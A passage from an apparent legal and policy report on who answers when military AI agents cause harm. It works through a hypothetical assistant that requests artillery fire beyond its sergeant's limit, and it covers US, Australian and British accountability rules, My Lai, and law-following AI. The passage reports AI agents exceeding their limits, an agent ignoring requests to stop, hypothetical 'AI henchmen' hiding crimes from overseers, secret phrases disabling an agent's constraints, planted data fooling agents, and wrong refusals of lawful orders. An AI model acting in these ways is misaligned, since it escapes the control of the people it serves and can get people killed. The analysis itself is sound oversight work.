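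Abraham objects that the 2022 version covers too much. In peacetime people generally may not injure one another, so it makes sense to make them pay for injuries their dangerous activities cause. In war the law permits some harm to civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target. If the state must pay for that harm as a wrong, the same strike is both permitted and wrongful. He also criticises Crootof for not settling whether injured people or only their governments could claim compensation. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate* that a rule close to strict liability would probably upset the existing balance of interests in the laws of war.

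Abraham's objection is weaker if the payment works like insurance and implies no wrong. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes such a scheme. For eighty years, US law has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for injuries and deaths from the hazards of war, and the paper proposes extending this to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. The scheme would suit the river case because the families would not have to explain why the assistant asked for fire. But it would do little to identify what went wrong, so it would need a separate investigation. The larger problem for every version is that powerful states would have to agree to pay.

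### The maker's defence under Boyle

A company that builds equipment for the US government can sometimes block a suit with the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had survived a crash into water during a training exercise but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, which made it hard to open against the pressure of the water. The government's contract had required an outward-opening hatch. The court reasoned that the government itself could not be sued for choosing a design, and that suits against companies for following its choice could undermine this protection. State law therefore gives way if:

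1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Officials can see on a drawing which way a hatch opens, but a trained model has no equivalent drawing. The Army can specify that an assistant should recognise 95% of vehicles and answer within two seconds, and the company then trains a model until it does. That specification leaves the rest of the model's behaviour open. Because training sets that behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, it may be that no engineer ever decided when the model will request fire.

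*Boyle* gives the example of a government contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it. State law can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the company can comply with both the contract and the law. An assistant with a performance target is much more like this air conditioner than the hatch. The defence would also generally fail if the Army had bought a stock product, such as a standard commercial model.

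The company might reply that the Army tested the finished model and approved that exact version. That approval fixes every number in the model, but it doesn't show that officials considered and chose the behaviour that caused the deaths. The company could also cite the AI strategy in which the Pentagon accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment", but accepting a general risk is very different from choosing an assistant that requests fire without asking. If the company has updated the model since the approval, it would have to show that the new version still conforms to what the Army approved.

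In the river case, the defence probably fails unless the Army deliberately asked for fire requests to be sent without the sergeant's confirmation. If the contract required confirmation for each request, the assistant didn't conform to it. If the contract didn't address confirmation, the Army never specified how the assistant should handle it. Anduril could hardly use the defence if its headset mishandled a spoken order, because the Army's specification doesn't include voice control.

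The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about. Rethinking SLIC, a legal website, points out that a self-learning weapon may develop behaviour its maker could not have foreseen. A company that tested its model thoroughly would therefore have more to disclose than one that hardly tested it. Plaintiffs could answer that failing to test was negligent, but they would need evidence of what proper testing would have found.

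### Hencely v. Fluor

Some federal appeals courts used to give makers a broader defence. They barred suits against any contractor that was part of combat activities under military command, even if it had violated its instructions. The Supreme Court rejected this rule in April 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan.

The facts come from the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Under a policy of hiring Afghans, a Fluor subcontractor employed Ahmad Nayeb, whom the military had approved despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Fluor had to supervise him and keep him in constant view outside his work site. But he was able to borrow tools he didn't need, build a bomb with them on the base, and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour on the day of the attack in 2016. The bomb killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier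 who had stopped Nayeb before he could reach a larger crowd, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor's lax supervision was the main contributing factor.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not bar his suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. A contractor has a defence if it did what the government told it to do, but not merely because it was working in a war. The case went back to the lower courts, where Hencely still has to prove his claim.

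Under *Hencely*, the company in the river case can't escape a suit just because the assistant was in a war zone. But the contractor in *Hencely*, Fluor, had allegedly disobeyed the Army's instructions, and an assistant disobeying a sergeant doesn't mean that the company disobeyed the Army. The families would have to identify something the company did or failed to do, such as training the model badly, skipping a test or ignoring reports from other patrols. If the company ran the assistant as a continuing service, with a duty to monitor it and correct faults, its position would resemble Fluor's quite closely.

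The manufacturer's best defence is probably that the battery officer decided to fire. The court left room for a defence where the challenged act is really the military's own decision, and an order to fire is plainly a military decision. The families could reply that they are challenging the software that sent a false request, not the order to fire, which was sensible given what the officer had been led to believe. That reply seems right to the extent that a court can judge the software without judging the officer, but the manufacturer would try hard to make the trial about the officer, the company commander and the approval of the link.

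Justice Samuel Alito's dissent predicted this kind of trial. He expected Fluor to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, which could force commanders to testify about wartime decisions. He also noted that the military is immune, so Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault. In the river example, the maker might similarly have to pay for the company commander's carelessness. That would be hard on the maker, but otherwise the families might get nothing.

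Foreign families would face further difficulties that Hencely, an American soldier, did not. They would need an American court with authority over the company, and that court might have to apply the law of the country where the shells landed. Alito complained that even finding out what Afghan law required would be daunting.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), defence contractors were poised to reconsider how they handle risk and price their contracts. AI companies may charge more, or ask the Army for very detailed specifications so they can rely on *Boyle*. These specifications could be useful if they cover the dangerous functions. If a contract forbids any fire request without the sergeant's confirmation, the maker knows what to build, and the families can cite that term if the assistant sends one anyway.

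## American, British and Australian rules on accountability for military AI

An army can decide before an incident which officer will answer for an AI agent. Australia's defence department requires a named official for each of its AI systems. Britain has senior officers for responsible AI across its defence ministry. The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons, and the assistant at the river probably does not count as a weapon under it. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, but by late November the public still had no evidence of whether the new version existed.

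### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The Pentagon first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012. The latest public version (Department of Defense, 2023) classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if a person watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, point them out and time the shot, provided the operator decides what to hit.

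A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, whereas a type of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that this distinction doesn't settle, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt down individual tanks and their attacks violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target.

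Because of the word "intended", the directive classifies a weapon partly by what people plan to do with it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire attack by themselves but are semi-autonomous in practice because an operator makes the final decision. This test suits agents poorly, since nobody intended the river assistant to write its own fire requests.

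### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both kinds of weapon must allow the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles near a ship needs less human judgment per shot than a drone looking for vehicles in a town. But the vagueness also makes the standard hard to enforce against anyone.

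The requirement is also mainly about design. A weapon can *allow* judgment that its crew has no time to exercise, as happened with the crew that shot down the Tornado. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons have a separate duty to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. An investigator could more easily use some of the specific duties. For example, the services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can and cannot do, and a missing certificate is much easier to prove than a lack of care.

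### When a weapon must stop or ask

One rule in the directive would suit AI agents well. A weapon must complete its attack within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues. If this rule had applied to the assistant, the river would have been its geographic limit. When the vehicle crossed it, the assistant would have had to give up the pursuit or call the sergeant.

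The rule only helps if the system detects that it is about to exceed its limits. An assistant that had misread "report vehicles" might detect no conflict when it contacted the artillery. A misaligned one might detect the limit and exceed it anyway, as OpenAI's agents did several times.

The directive's examples of what causes failure include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and enemy cyber-attacks, but not misalignment, where a system has learned the wrong objective. A hurried tester who worked through the examples one by one would miss it. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the definition of failure, which includes being unable to perform "as intended", is broad enough to cover misalignment. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

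### Senior review

An American autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the second review, they must verify, among other things, that operators can understand the controls, that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review.

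This process helps accountability because it ties a few named senior officials to each weapon reviewed, but it has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft. Patriot would probably fall under the second exception, even though it shot down two friendly planes in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

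Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive provides for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and a working group advises the military service on request, so the service that wants the weapon seems to have considerable influence over whether it is reviewed. Human Rights Watch also points out that the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review by 2019, and that in January 2023 a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. Families and voters can't see any approvals that officials may have signed.

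### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive therefore does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE, even though it is meant to attack, or the agents of Army Cyber Command, which has its own qualification scheme and governance board.

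These exclusions put all the parts of the river incident outside the directive, although together they killed people. The drones were unarmed, ordinary artillery shells are unguided munitions, and the assistant only sent a message.

One could reply that the assistant, its link and the guns made up a single weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly proposes treating the software-run "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The assistant would then have had to stop or ask at the riverbank.

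Even so, the combined system would probably count as semi-autonomous, and so need no senior review, because the battery officer decided to fire. That would be odd, because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which the assistant did. The officer only confirmed the target. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that plan and recommend fit in the current categories. The same uncertainty applies to an agent that ranks targets for a general, which could affect far more strikes than the river assistant.

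### NSPM-11 and the chain of command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The update should ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass towards a lawful objective.

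In ordinary usage an individual is a human being, so an AI agent cannot be part of this chain. It can work for somebody in the chain, but it has no authority of its own to pass on. Rivet, the headset maker, plans to let agents and robots "task each other", but some person would still have to be the source of every order. The definition doesn't settle which person that is when nobody gave the order.

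It is also unclear what it means for software to "respect" the chain of command. It could mean that an agent takes orders only from the right people and stays within those orders. It could also mean that neither the agent nor the company behind it obstructs a commander's lawful order, which a separate clause on vendors addresses. An assistant that never refused anything would satisfy the second reading but could still violate the first by sending a fire request that its sergeant knew nothing about.

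The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower than its heading suggests. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and it protects civil liberties and privacy. It then makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that "these obligations" are met at every level of command. The clause would plainly apply if the company commander had let the assistant spy unlawfully on Americans, but it does not mention the use of force, so it does not expressly cover shells that kill foreign civilians. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised "clear lines" of accountability, but the clause does not provide them for the use of force. Commanders still have their duties under the law of war and the Army's manual.

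The clause on assurance may matter more for agents. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including cyber tools and assistants, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set, which is close to the opposite of misalignment. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and correct it "as needed". A weekly review of the logs might meet that standard, but it would not have stopped the fire request.

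The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but none of its public provisions uses the term. They therefore don't require anyone to report or investigate an agent that exceeds its orders, although a planned classified annex might. Under the last clause, no one can enforce the memorandum against the government in court, so the families at the river could not rely on it.

### Has the Pentagon updated the directive?

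The Pentagon's 90 days to update its 2023 directive ran out on 3 September. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have a new version that it has not published. The 2023 directive was public from the start, so senators and campaigners could compare what the Pentagon did with what it had promised, which they could not do with a secret update.

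Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but hardly for an overhaul. Modest changes could still be useful, because the 2023 text dates from just after ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone was giving language models tools and letting them act.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, saw a danger in the speed. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) put six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

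1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations by AI?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights?
3. How does it balance speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates a system into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
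5. Have allies heard about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often?
6. Which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems?

The first and last questions cover software that only recommends targets, which the directive largely leaves out. The last has become more pressing since the Minab strike, which followed deep cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. But all the questions are about preventing or handling harm, not about which officer would be accountable for it.

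Congress may impose its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft defence bill. The House version is shorter and would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Neither version was certain to become law.

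### From starting an action to monitoring it

In April 2026, the Pentagon made unannounced changes to its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the new version describes current practice as human-in-the-loop, "in which a human initiates actions". It foresees a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says fast wars may require fully autonomous ones.

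This would change the supervisor's job considerably, because a supervisor who no longer starts each action has to notice that it is happening. The river incident already had this problem, since the assistant never showed the sergeant its fire request. A doctrine of this kind therefore needs at least a rule about what an agent must show its supervisor before it acts.

The passage is in a chapter on the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The document also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their operational areas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true today, but the doctrine describes keeping a human in the loop as a stage to move beyond.

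American officials have made a firmer statement abroad. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so there is no text to hold either country to.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

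In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters for the military's drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project team preparing the headquarters wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) adds that each service will set up its own component.

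The command is still a concept. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create it without a new law, but that the Senate must confirm its commander and that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent, however, reports that Congress must authorise a new command of this type. The Senate committee has proposed a rival version with more limited powers to buy equipment.

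The memo's mission statement is mostly about building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems. If the command also tests them and trains their operators, investigators could question one commander when a whole type of drone turns out to ignore boundaries, rather than several offices as they would now. But the unit that uses a drone may belong to a different commander, and each could blame the other. A written handover stating what the drone may do and who accepted its known faults would prevent much of that.

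The plan also includes new careers in robotics, which would give some units people trained to supervise machines, though the sergeant at the river would probably not be one of them. The command's mission is about unmanned vehicles, but the mistake at the river was in software that happened to steer two of them.

### Australia's Accountable Officer

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to all AI that the department and the armed forces use, in combat or in the office, whether or not it is a weapon. The exception is the signals intelligence agency, which has its own framework. Every AI-enabled function needs an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, who is accountable for its "actions, outcomes and decisions".

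The officer changes as the system moves from development to purchase to service, and the department must document each transfer. Before each handover, the outgoing officer must record the system's risks, limits and controls and explain them to the next one. This gives the successor notice of known faults, which would have helped a river commander who took over a company after the first stray flight.

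Accountable Officers can delegate authority down the chain of command in writing, but they remain accountable. They must ensure that users are suitably trained and choose the control model, which sets how people and the system share control. For example, they might require human approval of every action or let the system act under supervision. Australia's rules therefore make a specific officer responsible for deciding what level of human judgment is appropriate, whereas the American directive leaves it somewhat unclear who decides this.

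The policy lists no penalty and doesn't describe what happens to an Accountable Officer whose system kills the wrong people. Its examples of suitable posts, such as capability managers and design authorities, are far removed from the work of a patrol. The workload could also become unmanageable. American defence staff have built about one agent for every 30 people on GenAI.mil. At that rate a force of 90,000 would have 3,000 agents, and an officer accountable for hundreds of them couldn't know many of them well.

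Blycha and colleagues want software to enforce the Australian rules. Under their proposal, the department would register each system with its Accountable Officer and the authority that officer had delegated. Further delegations could narrow that authority but never widen it, and a separate program would check that each action was authorised before it was taken. If the sergeant's authority had required a person to confirm fire requests, the program would have blocked the assistant's message. This would probably work for limits that a computer can check, such as boundaries and types of message, but it would do less for a vague phrase like "report vehicles". The proposal still lacks a full technical specification and has not had a real test.

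### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024. It binds all three services and builds on ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control throughout their lives. The ministry has appointed responsible AI officers in each of its main parts, such as the Army.

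A British responsible AI officer oversees how a whole organisation handles AI, while an Australian Accountable Officer answers for a particular system. The British arrangement makes it easier to spot a problem that runs through many projects, such as nobody testing what agents do near the limits of their orders. It helps less after a single incident, because the officer could show that the Army had a sound process that a project team failed to follow. Investigators would then have to work out who in the team was responsible.

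### Whom each country would name for the patrol

Suppose first that the patrol is American. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the assistant, the drones or the shells, so no senior official had to sign for any of them. NSPM-11 requires the assistant to be controllable but doesn't assign that duty to anyone. The targeting doctrine points to the commander in whose operational area the shells fell, who is probably well above the company commander and may never have heard of the assistant. By Army custom, the company commander also answers for everything the company does. Investigators would have two commanders to consider, but neither rule would help them find out who had decided that the link could carry a request written by software.

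If the patrol is Australian, the assistant's Accountable Officer is on record before anyone fires. That officer has to explain the choice to let the assistant act under the sergeant's supervision but without the sergeant's confirmation. If a delegation allowed the company commander to approve links to the artillery, the Accountable Officer shares responsibility for that approval. If there was no such delegation, the company commander exceeded a written authority, which is a much clearer fault than failing to ask a question. All officials also answer for their own contributions, so having an Accountable Officer does not excuse the procurement office.

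For a British patrol, the Army's responsible AI officer could establish whether the assistant had gone through the checks in JSP 936. If it had not, whoever fielded it anyway is at fault. Otherwise, the investigation would then examine the chain of command and the company commander's approval of the link, much as the American one would.

If an officer is named in advance, an army under pressure may blame that officer and look no further. The Australian officer is better placed than the sergeant to object to that, because the sergeant could not see the fire request, while the officer had the power to forbid such requests months earlier. That defence of the rule fails if superiors give officers the title but overrule them when they ask for tighter controls. The record should therefore include any controls the officer requested and did not get.

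Accountability for the corporal's homemade report agent is harder to assign under all three countries' rules. The agent isn't a weapon under the American directive, and a British responsible AI officer may not know that it exists. The Australian policy covers it and requires an Accountable Officer before the company uses it, but the agent will get one only if a busy company recognises that a small program for tidying up radio messages counts as military AI.

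## Refusing orders: My Lai and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The national rules are all meant to keep an agent within its orders. But soldiers sometimes have a legal duty to disobey theirs, and the best-known American example is the helicopter pilot at My Lai who threatened to fire on his own side. If AI agents take over soldiers' work, somebody has to decide whether they should also refuse unlawful orders, and who chooses what they refuse. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over a version of the second question.

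### What Hugh Thompson did

On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company entered My Lai expecting to find a Viet Cong unit but found mostly old men, women and children. The soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people, according to Probasco and Jang (2025) in *Military AI*.

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying over the village in a small observation helicopter with two crewmen. At first they assumed artillery had killed the people they saw. Then they marked a wounded woman with green smoke to show it was safe to help her and, by their account, watched an American kill her. Thompson radioed that there was a lot of unnecessary killing going on. He landed beside a ditch full of bodies and asked Lieutenant William Calley what was happening. Calley, who outranked him, told him to mind his own business.

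Thompson took off again, saw American soldiers advancing on a group of villagers, and landed between them. He told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers during the rescue. The soldiers held their fire, and two gunship pilots flew the villagers to safety. Thompson's radio messages had reached headquarters, but nobody there had acted on them. The commander ordered the troops to stop only after Thompson flew back and reported the killings in person.

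The Army covered up the massacre for more than a year. When the massacre became public, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said Thompson was the only soldier at My Lai who deserved punishment, and tried to have him court-martialled. In 1998, the Army gave Thompson a medal for his bravery at My Lai.

### When a soldier must disobey

Calley said he had only followed the orders of Captain Medina, his company commander. International law leaves little room for that defence. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, someone who commits a crime on a superior's orders is still guilty unless three conditions are met: they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

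The American rule, in the Manual for Courts-Martial, is similar. Obeying an order is a defence unless the accused knew it was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The jury at Calley's trial applied a test of this kind and convicted him of murdering 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the test should be whether even the dullest soldier would have seen that the order was illegal. The appeal court rejected this in 1973. Calley had received a life sentence but served about three and a half years under house arrest.

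The duty to refuse is narrow because it covers only "manifestly" unlawful orders. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a court-martial can convict a soldier who refuses one that turns out to be lawful. A soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but will usually have to obey, or at most ask about, an order to shell a house that may hold enemy troops.

Courts enforce the duty to refuse unlawful orders by punishing people, which does not work on an AI assistant. For an assistant, a "duty to refuse" would be a design requirement that its maker and the army fielding it must meet.

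A variation on the river incident, in which the sergeant gives an unlawful order, shows what such a requirement would do. The patrol has just lost a soldier. The drone's pictures show a family in the vehicle, and the sergeant has seen the pictures but still orders the assistant to request fire. A human scout given that order would have to refuse it.

### The case for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should also refuse, at least if it works for a government. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user and obey the law only when breaking it would get the user into trouble. In one of their imagined cases, a president who is behind in the polls orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her rival. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They hack the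 bus, steer it off the bridge, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. Human officers would have a duty to disobey that order, and many would also fear prison, whereas the agents have no punishment to fear.

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues think that replacing these people with perfectly obedient machines would remove one of the main protections against tyranny. They add that such a machine might hide its crimes even from its own user, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. This would badly weaken command responsibility.

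They propose making agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but no rights, and training them to refuse illegal actions. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress should fund government agents only if they are law-following. Officials would have to demonstrate this before deploying them. Earlier scholars doubted such schemes because they thought programmers would have to translate every law into code, but language models can read the law as it stands. The idea also has a precedent in the ordinary law of agency, which, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), assumes that people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law.

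O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan press the demand hardest where the state uses its powers at home, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. War is a harder case because much of the killing in it is lawful. An agent that refused to help with any killing would be useless to an army, so a usable one would need to recognise which killings the laws of war forbid.

A law-following assistant might also have helped in the original river incident, even though nobody gave it an unlawful order. Before requesting fire, it would have had to consider whether the people in the vehicle were a lawful target. But an assistant that ignored the sergeant's limit might ignore the law too. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem, asking how anyone could know that an agent obeys the law when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase switches off its legal constraints.

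### Wrong refusals, enemy tricks and the commander's authority

An agent can misjudge the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Current models are far better, and the laws of war are short compared with tax law, but some difficulties remain however good the model is. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human notions such as intent, which are hard to apply to machines. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, but concede that many questions about what the executive may do never reach a court.

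Mistakes about facts are the bigger danger. Suppose one fire order in 1,000 is unlawful, and an assistant refuses 95% of the unlawful orders but also 2% of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would rightly refuse about ten and wrongly refuse about 200. Soldiers would soon stop listening to it. If it refused only orders that seemed manifestly unlawful, it might catch half of the unlawful ones and wrongly refuse one lawful order in 5,000. It would then rightly refuse about five orders and wrongly refuse about two. These rates are invented, but they show why a soldier's narrow duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders is a better model for a machine than a general duty to obey the law.

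An enemy could also exploit refusals. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) warns that enemies could plant false data in the environment like "cognitive land mines". If the assistant refuses whenever it sees children, fighters can put a child seat in every truck. They already use civilians as cover against human soldiers, but a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy in the army at once. Still, an enemy who can feed an assistant false data could also use it to provoke a strike, so an army has to guard against false data whether or not its assistants can refuse.

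The third objection is that a right to refuse weakens command. Commanders plan assuming that subordinates will carry out lawful orders. Armies already accept an exception for human conscience, but human refusals are rare and come one at a time. Thousands of assistants built on one model could all start refusing the same kind of order after a software update. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in court rulings, since one judge's decision might change how every law-following agent behaves. They propose that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country hear such disputes.

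An army could meet part of this objection by never letting an agent refuse an order to stop. CNAS describes a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent quickly deleted her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. Stopping can also be dangerous in war, for instance if a defence system stops during a missile attack, but then the person who gave the order is accountable.

### Refusing, reporting and intervening

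Thompson radioed a report, argued with Calley and finally put his helicopter and his crew's guns between the American soldiers and the villagers. Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that could do similar things over a future village. They call a system a *tool* if it has little discretion, a *coach* if it can question what soldiers are trying to do but the soldiers can ignore it, and an *enforcer* if the soldiers can't ignore it.

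At the river, an assistant that merely refuses withholds the fire request and tells the sergeant why. The sergeant can still call the battery by radio, so the refusal may not save the family. For the same reason, a wrong refusal does limited damage, usually a delay of the minute or so that the call takes. The damage is greater if the assistant is the only way to do something, as it might be with a drone that has no manual controls.

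The assistant could also report the order to the company commander. A report doesn't stop the strike by itself, and headquarters ignored Thompson's radio messages. But it has a legal effect that a refusal lacks. The sergeant in this version is a human subordinate about to commit a war crime, so ordinary command responsibility applies. Once the company commander knows about the order from the report, they must try to stop the strike or see that the sergeant faces punishment. Soldiers may come to see the assistant as an informer and switch it off. However, Probasco and Jang point out that reporting also gives a warning more force, since soldiers who ignore it may face consequences.

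Intervening would mean blocking the sergeant's own call, jamming the guns or, at the extreme, firing on American soldiers, as Thompson's crew was ready to do. Of the three options, only this one reliably protects the family from a determined sergeant, but it is also the only one in which a machine's mistake could leave a patrol defenceless or kill its members. Thompson landed among the bodies and spoke to the lieutenant in charge before he threatened anyone, and he risked his life and a court-martial by intervening. An assistant would act on a camera image and risk nothing. Probasco and Jang do not recommend enforcers, but they note that a coach might not have stopped Calley, who could have ignored the drone or shot it down.

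The best arrangement for now is probably an assistant that refuses manifestly unlawful orders, lets the sergeant override it, and reports every override to someone outside the patrol. Overriding a mistaken refusal would take only a few seconds, and the report would identify the sergeant if the order turned out to be unlawful. Calley might have overridden the refusal too, but headquarters would have had a time-stamped record of it.

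### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Suppose the patrol comes under attack from fighters without uniforms. The assistant mistakes them for villagers and refuses to request fire, and no one can override it. By the time the sergeant reaches the battery by voice, two soldiers are dead.

A human who had refused that order could face a court-martial. When an assistant refuses, there is little basis for criminal charges, because failing to fire on the enemy is not a war crime. Prosecutors could consider a charge of dereliction of duty if someone had skipped a required test of how often the assistant refused lawful orders. The company commander still answers to superiors, but could fairly say that somebody else had decided what the assistant would refuse. The soldiers' families could not sue the government, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the government is not liable for injuries arising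 from military service. They could sue the maker, which would have a weaker defense if it had added the refusal on its own initiative than if the Army had specified it.

Wrong refusals can also lead an army to stop using the whole system. CNAS reports that after the Patriot missile system shot down its second friendly plane in 2003, the US military effectively took it out of the rest of the invasion. A commander whose soldiers died because of a refusal would probably have every assistant in the company switched off the same day, including those that might later have stopped a crime.

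### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits Anthropic had set on the use of its models. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against them.

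When the talks broke down in late February, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation lets the department remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and forbid contractors to use them in department work. Other federal agencies can still buy the models.

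Anthropic's position differs from Thompson's in two ways. First, Thompson acted to stop a crime, while Anthropic's limits cover some uses that may be legal. American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 provides a way to approve them. Second, the refusal came from a company during a negotiation, not from a model during a battle. But Anthropic enforces its restrictions partly by building them into Claude, so a soldier could in principle run into one in the field.

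### Two courts, two answers

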